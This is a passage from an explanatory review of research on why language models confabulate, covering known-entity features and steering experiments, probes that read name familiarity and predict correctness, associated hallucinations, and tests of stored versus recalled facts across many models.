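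Lindsey and colleagues also report that they had to change the features by large amounts, relative to their normal activity, to get interesting effects. They conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism. Across all the prompts they tried, their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter, and they chose their published examples from that quarter.

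### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

The confabulation about Batkin was artificial. To study a natural one, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by each of two real researchers. One was Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, and the model replied that it couldn't confidently name anything he had written. The graph resembled the one for Batkin, with "can't answer" features active and known-answer features inactive. Increasing the activation of the known-answer features made the model invent a paper, and increasing it further strengthened the effect.

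Andrej Karpathy is much better known. The model credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active again, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially suppressed these known-entity and known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

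This is the best evidence that a known-entity signal can contribute to an error the model makes by itself. Karpathy's name activated the signal without intervention, and reducing it turned the false answer into an abstention. But the evidence comes from a single question, and the suppression was strong.

The error also differs from a response based on familiarity alone. The patient ME could give hardly any facts about people whose names she found familiar, whereas the model's answer drew on a correct association between Karpathy and deep learning. The error is more like that of someone who recalls that a sprinter ran for Italy and gives Rome as the birthplace. Since Karpathy has written papers, the model may also have stored a correct title but failed to retrieve it.

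*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors of this type, which it calls associated hallucinations, from guesses about people the model knows nothing about. It describes associated hallucinations as coming from a strong but false association with the subject, through much the same internal process that produces a correct fact. High activity in a known-entity feature would be accurate in such cases, because the model does know something about the person, and the error would be in what it retrieves.

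### Replications in other models

Several groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models. In a joint review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers at several other laboratories report that this work reproduced many of the original findings, though often with simpler behaviors. They also warn that an attribution graph traces how a model processes one prompt and doesn't give a general rule, and that in many cases the features leave too much of the model's activity unexplained to trace the important steps.

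A small test posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, ran the Batkin and Jordan sentences through the base version of Gemma 2 2B. It found 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. Adding them to the Batkin sentence at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. At five times normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6% and the top prediction was "course".

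The post takes this as confirmation that entity-recognition features can cause hallucination. But most of those features probably represent facts about Jordan, including his sport, so adding them gives Batkin some of Jordan's attributes and doesn't isolate a signal that a name is known. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the sport was random. The post's tests of removing features were negative. Removing the 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by about 30 percentage points, but so did removing the same number of random features. Removing 106 features shared by three known people had less effect than removing 535 random ones. The base model also had no tendency to decline by default, as expected if that tendency comes from later training.

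Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, ran a more controlled experiment on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. The questions, in Polish, asked who an athlete was. There were 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka subtracted the average vector for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the well-known ones, which gave a direction pointing from unfamiliar to familiar, and added it at layer 30 while the model wrote its answers. The model declined the following shares of questions:

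| Athletes | No steering | Steered toward familiar | Steered toward unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | — |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | — |

Brzezinka reports that steering toward unfamiliar also drove abstention to its ceiling for the obscure and invented athletes, but gives no separate figures for them. When steered toward familiar, the model wrote fluent biographies of athletes it didn't know or who didn't exist. This effect is much larger than the one Ferrando and colleagues got from the known-entity feature in Gemma 2. One possible reason is that Brzezinka's direction is a contrast, so steering toward familiar also steers away from unfamiliar. In Gemma 2 the two were separate features, and removing the one for unknown names had the larger effect.

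Brzezinka grouped the athletes by how well known they were rather than by whether the model answered correctly, so this direction may track exposure more closely than Ferrando and colleagues' feature does. It could also reflect the difference between real and invented names. Random directions of the same strength never made the model decline, but at high strengths they made its output nonsense, so they are a weak control. They show little more than that the familiarity direction is unusual in leaving the text coherent.

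A second direction, at layer 44, separated questions about unfamiliar athletes that the model declined from ones it answered. Steering the model against this direction lowered the rate at which it declined questions about those athletes from 73% to 36%. The direction was nearly unrelated to the familiarity direction, which suggests that the model represents a name's familiarity separately from whether to decline, and that familiarity comes earlier.

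The choice of features can be unreliable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some worked across several datasets, but the standard search often failed to find them, and a search in Llama 3 found none. A feature that seems general when tested on four types of name may therefore do worse on a fifth.

### Models that answer by default

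The explanation of confabulation based on the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, that a default of declining to answer fails to stay in place, can't apply to a model without that default. Brzezinka collected 1,600 answers from each of three other models, the Polish-language Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and none of them ever declined, although their internal activity still distinguished real names from invented ones. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities, so familiarity was not the only influence even in a model that does decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found that some models in its panel often replied that a name was unknown to them, while others always produced a confident biography.

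In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. The model got 235 of 784 factual questions right and 402 wrong, and declined the other 147. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of them mentioned a year. It never declined a question about an obscure older fact, although it got about two-thirds of those wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. The model seems to have learned to decline when a question mentions a recent date rather than when it doesn't know the answer.

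Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 features for ones that mark abstention or confabulation. Several were characteristic of abstentions, including one that promotes the opening word "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". The features that were more active before wrong answers concerned topics and phrasing, and none marked confabulation itself. A different autoencoder might find one that does, but the result fits a model that answers every question unless a particular cue stops it.

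Kazei's steering results also suggest that counting abstentions by a reply's opening words can overstate them. Adding a direction for declining, at 0.9 times the length of the model's own vector, made 97% of previously wrong replies open with the words of a refusal. Only 30% were refusals when read in full, because the model often wrote something like "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal activity, had about the same effect. The direction apparently controls the opening of the reply, and the model then continues by ordinary text prediction.

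Steering in the opposite direction turned most abstentions into wrong answers, but left at least 93% of correct answers correct. Removing the tendency to decline therefore didn't uncover hidden knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues detected abstentions by searching for common refusal phrases, so their count could include replies that open with such a phrase and then answer.

Kazei repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B at different steering strengths. At the highest strength, many times the model's normal activity, 87% of previously wrong replies became refusals. When the added vector was no longer than the model's own, 30% to 40% became refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Steering therefore affects Gemma at moderate strengths, but much less than the extreme settings suggest. Kazei steered along a direction for declining to answer rather than with the known-entity feature,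 so these results are only indirect evidence about the figure of almost 100% that Ferrando and colleagues obtained.

In the same study, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei takes this as a sign that the model declines by default, like Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The differences between these models probably come from how their developers trained them after the initial training on text.

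### Late signals to abstain

A rival account locates the failure in the balance between two sets of components, without any special role for names. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. For each question, they compared the model's score for its best opening token of an answer, $z_{\text{answer}}$, with its score for the best opening token of an abstention, $z_{\text{abstain}}$:

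$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. Because each layer adds its output to the same vector, the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. If earlier components add 8 and later ones subtract 5, the margin is 3, so the model answers despite the later components' clear signal to abstain.

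Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly found that a small share of components, typically about 5%, accounted for the decision to answer or abstain. Components that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining acted later and often too weakly. On average, the margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

They also tried amplifying the components. A tenfold increase in the strength of those that favor answering eliminated nearly all unnecessary abstentions, but even a 1,000-fold increase in those that favor abstaining hardly reduced the number of unwarranted answers. The second result is surprising because adding a single direction was enough to make Gemma 2 decline almost everything. Amplification can only scale up what the components already produce, so it won't help if they produce little or nothing useful on a given question. A factor of 1,000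 also takes a model far outside its normal range.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tendency to abstain is present from the start and something has to suppress it, whereas in these ten models the tendency to answer builds up first and the tendency to abstain develops too late. Nguyen and colleagues also used different questions, which either had no definite answer or were about passages that lacked the necessary information. Many such questions can be about familiar people and places. A familiar name could still contribute to the early tendency to answer, but their experiment didn't vary how familiar the names were.

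### From steering to natural errors

If adding a known-entity signal makes a model confabulate, then the signal can cause confabulation under the conditions of the experiment. If the model stops confabulating when the signal is removed, it normally depends on that signal to confabulate, provided that the removal hasn't damaged something else. Neither result shows that differences in the signal explain why a model confabulates about one name and declines to answer about another.

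The main obstacle to using steering experiments to explain a model's natural errors is the size of the change they make. If a model stopped declining to answer only when an experimenter raised a feature by 400 units, but the feature varied by no more than 40 units between the names people ask about, steering would succeed every time but the feature would explain almost none of the model's natural errors. Ferrando and colleagues used vectors about twice as long as the model's own, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed unusually strong interventions.

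Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B at every position while it was writing, so the steering could have produced the effect by directly influencing each new word, not by changing how the model processed the athlete's name. The direction also came from the same athletes used to test it. Brzezinka notes that to show that the model's own familiarity signal feeds into its decision, one would have to either intervene only on the question and use new names, or trace the effect through the steps in between.

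A direct test would use several hundred false answers that a model gave without steering. For each one, an experimenter would lower the known-entity feature to its typical level on names for which the model declines to answer. If 60% of the false answers became abstentions, and similar changes to unrelated features had little effect, the feature would be necessary for a majority of these errors. If only 5% did, most of the errors would need another explanation, such as a false association or a model that hardly ever declines. The same test on correct answers would show how many of those the model would also stop giving. The Karpathy experiment is a version of this test with one question and a larger change to the feature.

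## Whether a model's familiarity signal predicts correct answers

Steering can make a model invent a biography, but often only with changes much larger than the model's normal variation. Another approach is to read a name's familiarity from the model's internal activity, without changing it, and check whether the model then answers correctly. In the studies so far, the signal is very good at separating famous names from obscure or invented ones, but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones about famous names.

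### Famous, obscure and invented names

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) preceded the steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B. In it, Brzezinka tested four versions of the Polish-language model Bielik, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion weights. The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four groups: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each name, Brzezinka asked the model for one sentence on who the person was or what the place was, and recorded the model's activity at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer.

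Two measures describe how concentrated the activity is within one MLP layer. If $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, its share of the total squared activity is $p_i = a_i^2 / \sum_j a_j^2$. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy ($S$) are then

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If 100 neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, the IPR is 0.01 and the entropy is 4.6. If one neuron has half the total activity and 50 others share the rest equally, the IPR rises to about 0.26 and the entropy falls to 2.6. The IPR depends mostly on the few most active neurons, while the entropy is also sensitive to the many weakly active ones. Brzezinka started with the idea that recalling a fact should involve a compact set of neurons, and that confabulation should spread the activity more widely.

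In every model and every group of names, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. A probe trained on the same contrast reached 0.99 to 1.00. Picking the best layer and measure can produce a high value by luck, so Brzezinka repeated the selection with shuffled labels. For athletes, only 5% of the shuffled runs scored above about 0.71, well below the real results. Brzezinka counted a difference in either direction, so the results show that activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar names, but not that recall always concentrates it.

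Famous names were just as easy to separate from obscure ones (0.96 to 1.00). All of those names are real, so the signal is not merely a reaction to odd-looking invented names. Obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart (0.70 to 0.82). A model that has rarely or never processed a lower-league player's name has learned about as little about that player as about someone who doesn't exist. The scores for the two groups still differ somewhat, perhaps because the model is faintly familiar with some of the real names or because the invented ones combine word fragments in less natural ways. A system could use this signal to decide when to look a name up, but not to decide whether the person exists.

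The signal also carried over between types of name. A probe trained on one type and tested on another averaged 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. The largest drops involved cities, for which the questions began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for both, a probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly.

### Familiar athletes with false achievements

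Each model answered every question about the athletes five times, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the answers about the famous athletes. The strict standard required all five answers to pass a one-line check of factual correctness. The lenient standard required the right identity and sport and no important invented achievement, but allowed omissions and answers cut short by the length limit.

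| Bielik model | AUROC, famous or invented | Fully correct, strict (of 42) | Fully correct, lenient (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model separated famous from invented athletes almost as well as the largest, but it did not produce five answers that passed the strict check for any famous athlete. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added a false achievement, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. A familiarity signal does not help detect this error because Lewandowski's name is familiar.

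Brzezinka also tested whether the measures predicted which of the 42 famous athletes a model would get wrong. Eight comparisons, using different models and different cutoffs on the lenient grades, had at least eight athletes counted as right and eight as wrong. The better of the two concentration measures scored 0.68 to 0.78, and the probe scored 0.58 to 0.93. The shuffled data, with twice as many names, had produced values in the low 0.70s by chance, so most of these results are weak evidence of any signal. The 0.93, which Brzezinka calls suggestive, came from the largest model, which had only nine athletes counted as wrong.

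Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several answers to one question differ, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. These figures are higher than those for famous athletes alone, but the two sets are not directly comparable. The semantic entropy figures cover all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, about whom any biography is false, so some of the measure's success must come from separating known athletes from unknown ones.

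The models almost never refused or hedged, even when a name was unfamiliar. Their 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes included two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged reply. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged abstention, but another model, Gemma-4-12B, often declined the same questions under the same instruction.

The study graded answers only for athletes, and every grader came from the same family of models, although a manual check of 615 lenient grades found only two doubtful ones. The familiarity signal was close to its maximum in every model because famous and invented names are very easy to separate, so the test could not show whether familiarity improves with model size.

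### Ten levels of popularity

Brzezinka's follow-up replaced the split between famous and obscure names with 1,200 real Polish names, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented ones. In Bielik-11B, a probe's familiarity score rose with page views across the whole range (rank correlation 0.57). In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11, although their probes still separated real names from invented ones. Familiarity therefore comes in degrees in some models, as it does in people, but a probe can also detect little more than whether a name is real or invented.

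Accuracy rose with popularity too. Bielik-11B was right 6% of the time about names in the least-viewed tenth and 68% of the time about names in the most-viewed tenth. Across all the real names, the familiarity probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 which ones the model would mostly get wrong. The probe reached 0.91 for Qwen3-14B, but that figure is imprecise because the model got most of its answers right for only 7 of 240 names.

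A wider range of popularity can explain why these results are stronger than the weak ones for famous athletes. Suppose a model is right about 70 of 100 famous names and 10 of 100 obscure ones, and a score indicates only whether a name is famous. The score is no better than chance within either group, with an AUROC of 0.5. Its AUROC across both groups is 0.81, because most of the right answers are about famous names and most of the wrong ones are about obscure names. A probe can therefore predict accuracy well on a mixed set of questions without containing any information about whether a particular fact is right.

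Brzezinka found that the familiarity score still helped to predict errors after accounting for page views and type of name ($p = 0.013$ for Bielik-11B), so it seems to reflect more than popularity. The practical gain is less clear. The paper reports that filtering questions by the probe worked better than filtering them by page views, but its error scores, 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, appear to favor page views, since lower is better.

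### False answers that resemble recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues use Barack Obama to illustrate associated hallucinations. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model could use that association to complete a true sentence about Obama's life, or to state falsely that Obama was born in Chicago. (Their true sentence is that Obama studied in Chicago, which is itself a mistake: Obama taught law there but studied elsewhere.)

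The experiment used 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each one, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. A large change means the answer depended heavily on the name. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

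They then trained separate detectors to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. The AUROC values for Llama 3 8B were:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

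Popularity alone detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the internal signals did, but it detected associated errors no better than chance. The vectors contained a little information about associated errors, so right and wrong recall differ inside the model. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition. Cheang and colleagues selected these errors because they depended strongly on the name, so strong attention to the name was bound to appear in them. In two further tests that depend less on this definition, corrupting the vectors at the name or at the final token also had large effects on correct answers and associated errors, but smaller effects on unassociated errors. The cutoff is still somewhat arbitrary. Many correct answers must depend on the name less than the average correct answer does, and an error that depended on it to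 the same degree would count as unassociated.

Training a model to abstain also worked poorly for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had gotten right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly, so for associated errors the training did no better than declining at random. Training on associated errors instead raised the rate for such questions only to 33%.

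Associated errors more closely resemble the error Koriat describes, in which people think of Sydney when asked for Australia's capital, because in both cases what comes to mind is related to the question.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 95%. In Mistral 7B, the true answer's first token had a median rank of 42 on questions about obscure facts, but 6 on common trivia, so the right answer often ranked close behind the wrong one when the subject was well known. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), the rate of false answers rose in proportion to the logarithm of how much more popular the competing knowledge was.

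The evidence is mixed on whether models tend to give the more famous answer, but a false association with the question's subject can apparently matter even when general fame does not. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the true answer. If wrong and right answers came from equally popular groups, about half would do so even if popularity had no influence, so the lower end of that range is not evidence of bias. Between 20% and 40% of wrong answers appeared with the question's subject more often than the true answer did, which fits Cheang and colleagues' account better. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions about scientists with two candidate answers, and every model setting made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17% in those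 cases and 34% in the others.

### Predicting accuracy from the question

Some probes aim at correctness directly. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took a model's vectors at the end of each trivia question, before any answer, and averaged them separately for questions it then got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The difference between the averages gives a direction, and a new question with vector $h$ gets the score

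$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. They tested the trivia direction on other subjects in six models with 7 to 70 billion weights:

| Questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 |
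| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

A classifier that used only the text of the question did better than the internal direction on trivia in five of the six models, but the internal direction did better on people and cities in all six. The model's activity therefore contains information about whether the model will answer correctly that the classifier could not get from the wording, and this information carries over to new subjects. Word problems may be harder for the probe because success depends on reasoning steps the model has not yet taken when the question ends.

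It is less certain what the direction represents. In Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers about birth years concerned Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. Questions that the model answered with "I don't know" scored very low, below most wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as confidence, but a familiarity signal would produce the same pattern. Separating the two would require comparing right and wrong answers about equally famous people. Brzezinka tried this with athletes, but had too few of them.

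*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that on a reasoning task, four measures of a question's difficulty, including its length and number of premises, predicted correct answers on new data better than any probe applied before the answer. A probe may therefore work because it detects how hard a question is for models in general.

These studies differ more in their interpretations than in their measurements. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues test mixed sets of questions, where unfamiliar subjects account for many errors, and infer that models represent their own likely correctness. Cheang and colleagues isolate errors that depend on the subject's name, find that detection nearly fails, and infer that the internal signals represent recall, whether or not it is accurate. If most errors in a set don't depend on the subject's name, a detector of recall will also appear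 to detect correct answers.

### Detecting invented names in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied probes to a model's answer as the model wrote it. They had models write long replies full of names, dates and citations, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each item as supported or not. They then trained the probes to flag unsupported items from the model's vectors at each item's tokens.

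For Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the long answers, and a version that also adjusted some of the model's weights reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The higher figures are consistent with the weak results for familiar names because the tasks differ. A probe applied to the answer can use the unfamiliarity of an invented citation, even when the question is about a famous person, but that citation doesn't exist yet when a probe is applied before the answer.

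Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, with scores usually dropping by only 0.02 to 0.04. Such a probe has no access to how the other model produced the text, so at least part of what it detects must be how plausible or familiar the text is to the model reading it, rather than a trace of failed retrieval in the model that wrote it.

The probes are not yet accurate enough to rely on. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine items, the better probe found 72% of the unsupported ones. If a reply contained 900 genuine items and 100 unsupported ones, it would flag 90 genuine items and 72 unsupported ones. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to block doubtful answers to short questions, meaningfully reducing false answers also blocked about half of the correct ones. The labels were also imperfect. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labeling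 system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items.

Obeso and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to false relations between real things. For example, "Obama was born in Chicago" names a real person and a real city, so there is no invented name to flag. The limit is not absolute, because their labels sometimes covered whole phrases of this kind and the probes also detected some mistakes in mathematics. But Cheang and colleagues found this same sort of error the hardest to detect.

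### False answers at different levels of popularity

If a model declines to answer about names it doesn't recognize and is usually right about very famous people, most of its false answers should concern names in between. If it abstains on a share $q$ of questions and gets a share $c$ of its answers right, the share of questions with a false answer is

$$f = (1-q)(1-c)$$

Suppose a model abstains on 90% of questions about obscure people and gets 5% of its answers right. It then gives false answers to 9.5% of the questions. For moderately known people, with 30% abstention and 40% accuracy, it gives false answers to 42%. For famous people, with 5% abstention and 90% accuracy, the figure is 9.5% again. A model that never abstains would instead give false answers most often about obscure people, where its accuracy is lowest.

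Bielik-11B fits the second case. It never abstained in the follow-up study, so its false answers fell from 94% for the least-viewed names to 32% for the most-viewed. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B's false answers fell from 95% for the least popular people to 48% for the most popular. Associated errors, which resemble correct recall, rose from 1% of all answers to 14%, so they made up a larger share of the false answers.

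Testing for a peak requires a model that abstains, and a plot of its correct answers, false answers and abstentions across the same range of names. Two searches of recent preprints found no study with such a plot, although one may exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) could help produce one, because its benchmark scores abstentions as well as errors. It includes questions drawn from Wikipedia and questions about invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Brzezinka's follow-up covers the right range, but the grader marked about 88% of Gemma-4-12B's refusals as correct, so the curve for that model combines correct answers with abstentions. When the model did answer, its accuracy rose from zero in the least-viewed tenth to 25% in the most-viewed tenth.

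The first Bielik study includes a cruder comparison, from a check on Gemma-4-12B. The model declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, so it can have given false answers about at most 14. Of the 42 famous athletes, it declined all five times for 7, and all five answers passed the strict grader for another 7. The remaining athletes, at least 28, each had a failed answer, which is twice the maximum for obscure ones. A few of those failures may be refusals or answers cut short, but the difference is large, so false answers seem to have been more common for the better-known names.

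This fits the rising side of a peak. Athletes who are famous in Poland may be only moderately familiar to Gemma-4-12B, which has no special focus on Polish. Testing the falling side would require names that the model knows well. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers some indirect support for it. In all eight settings that gave models only the scientists' names, errors were less common when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%.

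## Tests of stored knowledge that models fail to recall

Three studies from 2026 use cues, as Tulving and Pearlstone did with people, to test whether a language model that gives a false answer has the right one stored. The cues are a passage from Wikipedia, the first letter of a word and the first token of an answer. In all three studies, models give many correct answers with a cue that they fail to give without one. It is hard to show, however, that the cue helped the model retrieve the answer rather than guess it.

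### Completing a passage and answering a question

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and let it continue. Models have very likely trained on Wikipedia, so this text recreates the conditions under which they learned the fact. One passage introduces Love and Money, a band formed in Glasgow in 1985, names three of its founders, and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. In another version of the test, the passage ends with a question asking for the bassist's name.

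To test recall, Calderon and colleagues asked four questions without the passage. In two, they asked for the bassist, and in the other two they reversed the fact and asked which band Paterson had formed with the three other founders. A model answered each question eight times and passed that question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. They counted a fact as stored if the model passed either of the passage tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions.

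The models answered the four questions both with and without reasoning, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. They always took the passage tests without reasoning, because it might have let them work out a fact they had not stored. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | Not stored | Stored, recalled directly | Stored, recalled only with reasoning | Stored, not recalled |
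|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main limit on such models is now recall rather than storage. They also argue that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its access to those facts. In their results, however, access also seems to improve with size. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 4B recalled 24% of the facts it had stored, and Gemma 3 27B recalled 47%.

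Popularity affected recall more than it affected storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 85% from the most-viewed pages and 63% from the least-viewed.

Nearly all the models also did worse on the reversed questions when they had to produce the answer. When they chose from four options, the reversed questions were about as easy as the others, and easier for nine models. People can likewise recognize answers they couldn't recall, as in Hart's experiments.

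### Why the passage test may overstate storage

The passage tests are more lenient than the questions, which inflates the gap between storage and recall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any single test of a fact, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It then passes at least one of two passage tests, and all four questions, with probabilities

$$1-(1-0.9)^2 = 0.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

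The model would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to be unable to recall a third of them, even though the passage made no difference. In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, so the distortion is smaller, but the choice of criterion still matters. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 83% of the facts it had stored and both reversed questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only 65%. If only forward questions count, such as naming the bassist of a given band, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its stored facts rather than 35%.

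A passage can also help a model guess. A model might have learned elsewhere that Paterson was a Glasgow bassist of the 1980s, and complete the passage correctly without having stored his connection to Love and Money. Calderon and colleagues tried to avoid this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro select only answers that it judged hard to guess. But guessing gets easier the more a model knows about related subjects, so the fact that the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, passed the storage test for only 14% of the facts doesn't show how well GPT-5 could guess.

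Passages about events after a model's training data ended would give a direct estimate of how often it guesses correctly, because every correct completion would have to be a guess. Tulving and Pearlstone made a comparable check for guessing. Until someone checks the models' completions this way, 95% to 98% is better read as an upper estimate of what the models had stored. That range also applies only to facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, not to everything a user might ask about a person.

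### Recovering facts through reasoning

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly. This is surprising because each question asks for a single fact and doesn't require several steps of inference. Calderon and colleagues propose that the reasoning supplies a cue. A model asked where the band Oasis played its first show might start by writing about the band's early days in Manchester, which could help it retrieve the name of the Boardwalk club. The passenger on the bus does something similar by trying out contexts.

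Reasoning might instead only make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck. In that case, the model should not give the right answer more consistently, but models trained to reason did. Calderon and colleagues told the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, to think step by step. Most of them then got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, so more varied answers may better explain their results.

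A model could also deduce the answer from other facts. Oasis came from Manchester, and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, so the Boardwalk would be a sensible guess. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely because reasoning recovered at most about 20% of the facts that models had not stored. But a model that hasn't stored a fact has probably also stored less about the subject, so it has less to reason from. The researchers acknowledge that deduction would partly predict the same pattern. Better retrieval is the simpler explanation for questions about single facts, though the experiment doesn't rule out deduction.

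Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 percentage points for the least-viewed pages, where direct recall was weakest, and by 11 points for the most-viewed.

### Unilateralism and the first letter

A passage contains a lot of information, so other researchers have tried much smaller cues. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six Qwen and Llama models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word each one described. Each model gave 21 answers per definition, its most probable answer and 20 randomly sampled ones, and failed only if none contained an acceptable word. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese words, which were harder by design.

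In the clearest case, the target word was "unilateralism", defined as the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but it chose "unilateralism" from four options regardless of their order. When the experimenters told it that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never produced the word in another 20 samples without the letter, or in 20 with a wrong letter.

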